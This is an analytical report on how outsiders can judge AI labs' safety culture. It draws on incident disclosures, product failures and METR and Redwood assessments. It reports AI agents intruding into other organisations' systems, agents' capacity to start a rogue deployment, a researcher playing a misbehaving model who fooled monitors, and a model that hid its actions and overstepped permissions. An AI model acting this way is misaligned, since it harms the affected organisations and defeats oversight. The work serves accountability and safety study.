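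### Checking what companies say

In an editorial in *Science*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with reporting that their models had compromised other organisations' systems, but argues that people outside the labs had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

Outsiders can depend on AI labs for evidence about safety incidents. Anthropic's review found intrusions that the first two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed, and without the review they might never have found out. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, study records of the Hugging Face attack, but chose the period they could examine.

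Outsiders can sometimes find what an agent did on the open internet, but they can't see what its developer knew at the time. Hugging Face detected its intruder without help, though it couldn't identify the source. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the German wiki, where about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records to link the same groups of agents to several other websites. OpenAI replied that much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

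Outsiders have to ask the company itself some of the most important questions. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) asked Meta whether it had notified any federal agency, whether anyone was monitoring the tests in real time, and whether any of its models had previously gained unauthorised access that Meta had not disclosed. A senator can ask publicly, but a letter does not oblige the company to answer. Meta had told Osmonbekov (2026), for the article *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that it would publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

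### Credit for companies that report themselves

A disclosure is stronger evidence about a lab's safety culture when the lab could have kept the incident secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab would publish 80% of the incidents nobody else knows about, and a careless lab 20%. The careful lab is then four times as likely to publish such an incident. If the victim has already gone public and investigators are tracing the attack, the careful lab might admit the incident 98% of the time and the careless one 90%, so an admission is almost no evidence of which kind of lab made it.

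OpenAI's admission of 21 July is closer to the second situation, although it came only a day after the company found the evidence. Anthropic's admission of 30 July is closer to the first, because the victims had noticed nothing. Even so, Anthropic was not entirely free to stay silent, because it had already told Irregular and was contacting the victims, any of whom might have talked. Irregular was also testing other companies' models in the same environment. Meta confirmed its case after journalists had found it, so outsiders can learn least from its confirmation.

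Outsiders also have a practical reason to be more lenient with companies that report their own incidents. Suppose a lab finds an incident nobody else has noticed, and there is a 20% chance that it will leak and the lab will lose 100 units of public trust. If the lab stays silent, it will lose 20 units on average. If the public punishes an honest report as harshly as any other bad news, and the lab would lose 30 units by publishing, it does better to hide the incident. If honesty reduces that loss to 10, the lab does better to publish. Careless labs would have the same incentive, so disclosures would become weaker evidence of good culture, but the public and other labs would hear about more incidents. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had published, and it praised OpenAI for doing so.

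Still, credit for reporting shouldn't cancel the blame for the incident, or a company could earn goodwill by being careless and then reporting the results. A voluntary system also lets the company decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which appeared on 16 September with the six further cases, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that it was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Both are better than having no process, but they came after Reuters exposed the wiki case, and OpenAI can change the framework whenever it likes.

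Giving labs credit for reports also does nothing to make them look for incidents. The disclosures Mascellino described at the end of September came from three of the six companies that signed the White House Accord. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also train frontier models but were not among the three. They may have searched their records and found nothing, searched and kept quiet, or never searched. In the table of invented labs, Lab B's low count came mostly from poor detection. Even a lab with no incidents to report could give outsiders useful information by publishing how many test runs it searched, how it searched them and when it finished.

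## Whether product failures reveal how a company handles catastrophic risk

Outsiders can observe product failures more easily than mistakes in a lab's internal tests, because the public uses the products. When a chatbot flatters a troubled user or praises Hitler, people often infer that its developer probably handles severe risks badly too. If they are right, outsiders could use these failures, which happen every year, to judge how a company handles catastrophic risk without waiting for a catastrophe.

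### Arguments for and against the inference

The best reason to think product failures reveal how a company handles catastrophic risk is that ordinary and catastrophic risks may share causes inside the company. The same chief executive sets the deadlines that affect both, and the same managers may run the release meetings. Managers who get used to overruling testers about a chatbot's tone may find it easier to overrule one worried about biological weapons. Small failures would then be evidence of a habit that also affects large decisions.

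But the people who judge a chatbot's tone may never meet the people who test whether a model can help make a weapon. The two teams can have different budgets, expertise and authority to stop a launch. A company may also deliberately release ordinary features quickly because it can reverse a bad update within a day or two. It would be sensible for the company to save most of its caution for harms it can't reverse, such as the theft of model weights.

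A company with more users will also tend to have more public failures, even if it is just as careful as a smaller one. If each user has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of triggering a failure bad enough to make the news, a company with 500 million users would have about 50 such failures a year, while one with 5 million users would have about one every two years.

How much product failures reveal about a company's handling of catastrophic risk depends on how far the same people, rules and pressures govern both kinds of risk, which can vary between companies.

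### Minor injuries and major accidents

Safety researchers have argued about a similar inference in factories for almost a century. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies and found one serious injury for every 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

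Many managers concluded that if they prevented minor injuries, deaths would fall in proportion. That doesn't follow from the ratios, and the evidence for it is mixed. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, injuries and illnesses recorded by private employers fell 38% between 2008 and 2023, from 3.9 to 2.4 per 100 full-time workers, while fatal injuries at work fell only about 5%, from 3.7 to 3.5 per 100,000 full-time workers. Saloniemi and Oksanen studied Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991 and found that deaths tended to be higher when fewer accidents were reported, with a correlation of −0.82 between fatal and non-fatal accident rates. Poor reporting may explain part of this, as it did for the invented Lab B.

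Other research supports a weaker version of the triangle. Yorio and Moore found that, among more than 25,000 US mining establishments, those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death.

These findings are compatible if minor accidents predict major ones only when the two share a cause. Heinrich's ratio was about accidents of the same kind. A near-fall from a scaffold is evidence about the risk of a fatal fall, but a count of cut fingers is little guide to the risk of an explosion. BP's Texas City refinery, for example, had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

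For AI, this suggests that the kind of product failure matters. A model lying to users about what it has done is more like a loss-of-control accident than a model making tasteless jokes is. But how managers responded to the jokes could still be informative if the same managers would be responsible for responding to the lying.

### Do the two go together among AI companies?

The AI Safety Index allows a rough check because its panel grades companies on both kinds of risk. Its Current Harms domain covers benchmark results, documented harms and military use. Its Risk Assessment domain covers how companies test for dangerous capabilities. Converting the letter grades to numbers on the Index's own scale gives a correlation of 0.60 between the two domains across all nine companies.

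Nearly all of this correlation comes from the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do better than most of the others in both domains. Among the remaining six, the correlation is −0.33. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment, while Meta got a D- for current harms and a D+ for risk assessment. The reviewers criticised Meta's record on children's safety, which had led to a jury finding of $375 million, but the company had also expanded its internal and outside testing.

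Neither correlation deserves much weight. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.9 for nine companies and −0.9 to 0.7 for six, and it assumes the companies are a random sample, which they aren't. The same panel graded both domains, so a good general impression of a company could have raised both grades. The domains are also imperfect measures of what outsiders want to know, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that Current Harms probably understates real harm.

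### How much a failure shows by itself

Suppose a company with a weak safety culture has an 80% chance of a visible product failure in a given year, and a company with a strong one has a 60% chance. Both figures are high because even careful companies release many products to many people. An outsider initially thinks a company is equally likely to have a weak or a strong safety culture, and then sees one of its products fail.

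Out of 100 weak companies and 100 strong ones, 80 of the weak and 60 of the strong would have a failure. The chance that a company with a failure has a weak culture is therefore 80/140, or 57%. The failure raises the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 57%, because its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. A year without a failure would be stronger evidence. Only 20 weak companies and 40 strong ones would avoid one, so the estimate would fall to 33%.

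The outsider still has to infer how a company handles catastrophic risk from how it handles its products. Suppose 70% of the companies whose product work shows a weak culture also handle catastrophic risk badly, compared with 40% of the others. The outsider would then have put the chance of bad handling at 55% before the failure, and should put it at 57% afterwards. A headline about an embarrassing chatbot should therefore hardly change her estimate, and she needs to find out how the company came to release the chatbot.

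### OpenAI's flattering chatbot

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

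This resembles the hypothetical release meeting, in which a tester has an odd result and no proof, but OpenAI's testers had a less specific worry. They were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, so a careful manager could have made the same mistake.

The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this was part of the release process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

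OpenAI also said that the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. Expert testers could object, but the decision-makers, whom OpenAI identified only as "we", did not have to act on their objections.

OpenAI's account also gives outsiders reason to doubt that product failures reveal how it handles catastrophic risk. OpenAI described its review of general behaviour as "less robust and formalized" than its review of the severe risks it was tracking, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If this is accurate, a failure in the first review is weak evidence about the second. But OpenAI is the only source for the comparison, and it also chose which review got less attention.

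After the failure, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users looked good. A case from September 2026 suggests that the promise had some effect. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model had become less lazy, but it was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission or used outside tools even if that might be unsafe.

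These faults are closer to catastrophic risk than flattery is, since a more capable model that hid its actions and exceeded its permissions could be very hard to control. In 2025 OpenAI mostly just tracked deception, but in 2026 it cancelled a planned October release partly because of deception. However, the decision came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when even a careless company would have been nervous about releasing a model that overstepped its permissions. The case also doesn't show that safety staff can stop a release that the company's leaders want. The Index's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews severe risks.

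### Grok in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly refused to use search results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without approval. In May, after Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X, xAI said someone had bypassed its review process. It promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the instructions without review.

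The next failure came less than two months later. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a code update that had accidentally brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours, and that xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions.

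xAI's explanation was technical, and so were these remedies. Outsiders learned which code had failed but not who had approved the update or who could have stopped it. By the company's own account, one employee had been able to change Grok alone in February, and any review in July had failed to catch the problem. The release of Grok 4 without a system card came in the same month, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), so in this case a product failure and poor reporting on severe risks did occur together.

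The failure of January 2026 was much more harmful. In December xAI had built its image editor into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photograph. Users asked Grok to undress real people, and it often complied. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He suggested that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes cause unexpected results, which xAI would fix as bugs. He did not explain in that statement who decided to release the editor or whether anyone had objected.

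Former employees gave a very different account to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation:

- Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities.
- Those teams had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.
- Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok.
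- For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three people.

The last point weakens the argument that different teams handle different risks. The same tiny team was responsible for preventing major harms such as users building cyberweapons. Three of the senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December, shortly before the scandal, that they were leaving. Some of the Post's sources were anonymous, and xAI did not respond to its questions, but the reporters also had internal documents.

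Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company neglected both kinds of risk. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers his lawsuit, which says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that his warnings covered discrimination and information about weapons. He repeated his concerns at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026). Kim has a financial interest in the case, and no court has yet ruled on his claims. Another former employee, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, claimed that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. If that is true, it could affect the company's decisions about any hazard.

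The Index's reviewers also found that xAI had not defined who makes decisions under its safety framework and had no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. So outsiders cannot tell who at xAI could stop a launch over catastrophic risks either.

### Which details count for more

The outsider who reached 57% after a visible failure can now take into account what she has learned about the process. The invented percentages in this table show how often each detail would turn up after a failure at each kind of company.

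| Detail | Weak culture | Strong culture | Likelihood ratio | New estimate of weak culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reversed the release within days | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 50% |
| Good metrics outweighed testers' vague unease | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 68% |
| A similar failure followed a promised fix | 40% | 10% | 4 | 84% |
| Managers overruled specific, repeated warnings | 30% | 5% | 6 | 89% |

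OpenAI's sycophancy update fits the first two rows. Together, they would put the estimate at about 62%, not much higher than the failure alone did. The Grok cases fit the last two rows, if the former employees' accounts are accurate. She shouldn't simply multiply the ratios for those two rows, though. A company that ignores warnings is also likely to repeat its failures, so the second detail adds less than it would alone.

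Other details help an outsider infer from a company's product failures how it handles catastrophic risk. With the earlier figures of 70% and 40%, an 89% chance of a weak culture implies a 67% chance that the company handles catastrophic risk badly. If the outsider learns that the same two or three people cover both kinds of risk, she might change those figures to 90% and 20%, which would raise the 67% to 82%. If she learns instead that a separate, well-funded team can block a dangerous release, she should move the two figures closer together.

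She also has to consider how she learned each detail. OpenAI itself disclosed its testers' unease, whereas the warnings at X became public through former employees. If a company had kept both kinds of detail secret, her estimate would still be 57%.

Regulators can demand the missing records. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reports that Ofcom was investigating, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service. The answer would have shown whether anyone had properly considered the danger before the launch. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open in October. That month, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties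 on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, so the public may never get a full answer about the risk assessment.

The European Commission is also investigating X over Grok. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the act's rules on systemic risk should have helped prevent the scandal. If the Commission publishes what X's managers knew before December 2025 and who approved the launch, outsiders will no longer have to rely on former employees for these details, which are the most informative part of the story.

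## What outside assessors saw when companies let them in

A company can also open its records voluntarily, as several labs did in 2026 for the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR had been in a much weaker position when it first looked at OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, because it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the labs. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to call that work an audit.

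Three assessments from 2026 gave outsiders information they could not have found in public documents. Outsiders can learn something about safety culture from the findings and from the terms on which the companies let the assessors in, although none of the assessments was designed to measure it.

### AI agents inside four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company decided which of its non-public information the public report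 could include.

METR mainly examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but could not have made it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

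These conclusions are mostly about models, but the findings on monitoring reveal more about the companies. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could fail if someone disabled or fooled them. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Outsiders could not have discovered this weakness from a policy that promised monitoring. It counts in Anthropic's favour that one of its employees initiated the exercise.

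METR was frank about the weaknesses of its own process:

- A company could leave without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves. METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.
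- METR needs good working relationships with the companies, and this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The companies had no power to block the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR stands by its conclusions, but its rule for mentioning redactions protects readers who want to know about rogue deployments more than those who want to know about safety culture. If METR had learned that a manager dismissed a warning about monitoring, that might not have changed its conclusion about what agents could do. In that case, the company could have removed the incident without readers knowing.

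A reader who commented on the published summary thought the problem was more fundamental: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That may have become less true since the White House Accord, because its signatories now have to find outside auditors, though they can choose which ones.

### What a silent exit hides

Under the pilot's terms, a company could have read METR's private report on it, disliked the findings and left without saying so. In the earlier disclosure examples, a seller's silence was revealing because buyers knew he had something to disclose. If a company left silently, outsiders wouldn't know it had anything to disclose.

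Suppose an assessor works with half of all AI companies, chosen at random. A careful company that starts an assessment has a 90% chance of finishing it, and a careless one has a 40% chance. An outsider notices that a company is missing from the published report.

| What the outsider knows | Chance that a careful company is missing | Chance that a careless company is missing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
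| The company started the assessment | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Nothing, because exits are silent | 55% | 80% | 1.45 |

In the second row, most of the missing companies never started working with the assessor, so their absence is only slightly suspicious. If the assessor worked with only one company in ten, the ratio would fall to 1.05 and an outsider could ignore the absence.

xAI, for example, is not among the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. Because exits were silent, its absence tells outsiders almost nothing about it. Nor can they learn much from the fact that all four named companies finished, since METR would not have named a company that left.

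METR had a reason to let companies leave quietly. Its pilot had no established template, and a company that feared an embarrassing result might otherwise have refused to join. This option may bring in more companies and produce more findings, while making it harder to draw conclusions about the companies that are missing.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), sets out the terms.

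The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could answer seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question, chose the dates the investigators could examine, and could redact any non-public information apart from the general terms of the investigation. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

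OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them the same, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators significantly expanded and revised their report over the course of the visits. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but if it had stopped after two days, outsiders would have had a less accurate report and couldn't have known it was less accurate.

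The terms excluded nearly everything that would have revealed how OpenAI's managers behaved. The investigators could not assess how well the safeguards worked, how far the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems, or how good the company's investigation and planned fixes were. They also did not look into whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, and that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May. Anyone judging OpenAI's safety culture would want to know whom that team told and what happened next, but May was outside the agreed dates. OpenAI also published its own account, and Forlini reports that the company admitted some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The investigators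 did not see that account before publication and were not allowed to check it.

They also had too much material to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. It often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and some of its mistakes went unnoticed for a while. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they warned this dependence could weaken the investigation.

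Critics focused on the terms of the investigation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter wrote, "This cannot be called an independent report in any sense". The commenter praised the investigators' work but argued that OpenAI could redact what it disliked and refuse access next time, yet still get good publicity for letting outsiders in. Another commenter thought the investigators should have asked to extend the dates covered once they learned that the agents' planning had begun earlier, and withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused.

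Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They thought it very valuable to bring in independent researchers while the company was still working out what had happened. They also thanked its staff for answering questions during a busy period. A more sympathetic commenter on LessWrong agreed that many questions remained but considered the result "much better than just having a first party report".

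The two sides are partly judging different things. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, because the investigators could compare the agents' messages with over a thousand transcripts, but it is very little evidence about how OpenAI is run. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they noted. That is reassuring about their findings, but it doesn't cover questions they had no permission to ask.

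### A critical review of Anthropic's risk report

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had become too good for most of Anthropic's autonomy tests to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

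METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR had several objections to the survey besides its small size. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. The survey also told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous level of capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's earlier experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

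Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up in the same way with staff who had given the reassuring answer. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

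Following up with only one side can bias a result even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of the 16 believe that the model meets the threshold. Two of them misread the question and answer "unlikely", and two of the other 12 misread it and answer "likely". The first count is four, which happens to be correct. If the company rechecks only the four people who said "likely", the two who misread the question correct themselves and the count falls to two.

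This resembles a release meeting in which the tester has to justify her concern while nobody questions the people who feel confident. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff, though it saw only summaries of them. Anthropic had also published the five original answers in the model's system card. The survey therefore looks more like the result of an unexamined habit than an attempt to deceive. Such a habit matters to someone studying safety culture because it could affect the assessment of a more dangerous model.

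METR thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak, but it still agreed with the company that the risk was very low. METR's own tests suggested the same, and people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of research.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it let METR publish without redactions. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer. A careless company would have been more tempted to use the veto. However, Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. Anthropic deserves a little less credit for not using the veto, because using it would have been embarrassing. But Anthropic had also agreed to those terms, which made a veto harder to hide than a silent exit.

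The review is also evidence about METR. If an assessor approves every report, readers learn nothing from its approval. If it approves 90% of sound reports and 30% of weak ones, it is three times as likely to approve a sound report as a weak one. Outsiders can learn which kind of assessor it is only by seeing it criticise someone. METR's verdicts vary. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which examined a different report on the same model, METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

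Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" by October. METR published two results the following month. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

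The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing and what reason Anthropic gave, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

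### How much assurance the assessments give

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for how far people can rely on an audit of a frontier developer. Auditors mostly take the company's word at the lower levels and look for deception at the higher ones.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of the model and some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
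| 2, moderate | Months; decision records and interviews with staff in several departments | Sloppiness, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
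| 4, very high | Continuous; inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden projects | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered level 1 the best anyone had achieved and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. The costs are loose estimates.

The three assessments do not fit the scale neatly because METR and Redwood did not design them around it. The terms of the assessments suggest the following placement.

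| Assessment | Time | Company's control over publication | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | One month | Silent exit and redaction, but no veto over the final report | 1, with some features of 2 |
| Investigation at OpenAI | Six days on site | Redaction | Below 1 for the company as a whole, though with deeper records on one incident |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report | About seven weeks | Veto and redaction | 1 |

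The Frontier Risk Report goes beyond level 1 because it covers how companies used and monitored AI internally, not only how one model behaved. But METR still depended on the companies for much of that information. For the Anthropic review, METR saw internal documents and could question staff in a shared chat channel, but it was checking an argument Anthropic had chosen to make.

Brundage and colleagues explicitly include an assessment of safety culture only at level 3, but at level 2 auditors can interview staff about how they make decisions in practice and read records of escalated concerns. None of the three assessments did this across a whole company.

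### What full access would show

Suppose an auditor at level 3 arrives a month after the invented release meeting. She can read the original release plan, the tester's message and the manager's reply, and interview both people. A year later, she can check whether the tester was promoted or left. She could see almost everything in the table of what stays inside the lab, but not what two more weeks of testing would have found.

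The auditor's biggest advantage is that she can look at many such decisions, since requests for more time probably come up every few months. Suppose a careful company grants 60% of reasonable but expensive requests, and a careless one grants 20%. If she sees one request and the company grants it, the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1 in favour of the careful company. If she sees ten and the company grants six, the ratio is 3⁶ × (0.4/0.8)⁴, or about 46 to 1, assuming the decisions are independent.

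To use these figures, she has to decide which requests were reasonable, and two competent auditors might disagree about that. She also can't observe how managers would act if far more money were at stake than in any of the ten cases. Brundage and colleagues accept that when the stakes are very high, someone who expects a company to take every chance to deceive its auditors would not rely even on level 3.

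### Do staff surveys predict accidents?

An auditor with full access could also survey the whole staff about safety climate, the usual term for employees' perceptions of how much priority safety gets where they work. Researchers have tested such surveys in ordinary workplaces for decades.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found a correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and later injuries. Workplaces with a better climate tended to have fewer injuries, but the relationship was modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces with a below-average climate would have an above-average injury rate, compared with 42% of those with an above-average climate, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

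The relationship is stronger when researchers measure perceptions shared by a whole group. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and accidents and injuries, but only −0.14 for individuals' perceptions. An auditor should look at each team's results separately, because a company-wide average could hide a serious problem in the one team that tests for dangerous capabilities.

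Beus and colleagues also found that injuries predicted later safety climate (a correlation of −0.29) slightly better than climate predicted later injuries. People who have seen colleagues get hurt probably think worse of their employer's safety, so staff at an AI lab that has never had a serious accident might give good answers partly because nothing has gone wrong yet. Climate also predicted injuries less well when the researchers counted them over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide.

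The studies provide limited evidence about catastrophic risk because they mostly measured injuries to workers, which are frequent enough to count. Injury rates can miss that risk, as they did at the Texas City refinery, which had a low rate before its explosion. Nobody has been able to test whether staff surveys predict catastrophes at AI labs, because no lab has had one. Poor survey results would still be a good reason to investigate, but a survey can't show that a lab is safe.

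### How people behave when assessors are present

People also behave differently when they know someone is assessing them. Srigley and colleagues (2014) measured this in a Canadian hospital with electronic counters on its soap and hand-gel dispensers. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor could see them as when none could.

Inspections may change results much less than they change visible habits. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during surprise inspections with those admitted in the weeks before and after. Among patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. The difference suggests that staff were slightly more careful while inspectors were present.

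AI labs have had much more warning than those hospitals. OpenAI agreed the dates and questions in advance, and the nine researchers knew their employer could redact the report. Employees who talk to an assessor there now will also remember the three colleagues OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later.

An assessor can partly avoid this problem by reading records that staff wrote before they knew about the assessment. That will become harder if assessments become routine, because staff will expect someone to read their messages. The tester might then describe her odd result more carefully, and the head of product might wait to answer her until they were alone in the corridor.

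## Giving up the freedom to decide later

Assessors can report what managers have already decided, but outsiders worry more about decisions managers have yet to make. A company can respond by self-binding, which means giving up the freedom to decide later so that others can rely on its promise. This is a form of tying hands, and it works only if the company can't easily take that freedom back.

### Why less freedom can make a promise believable

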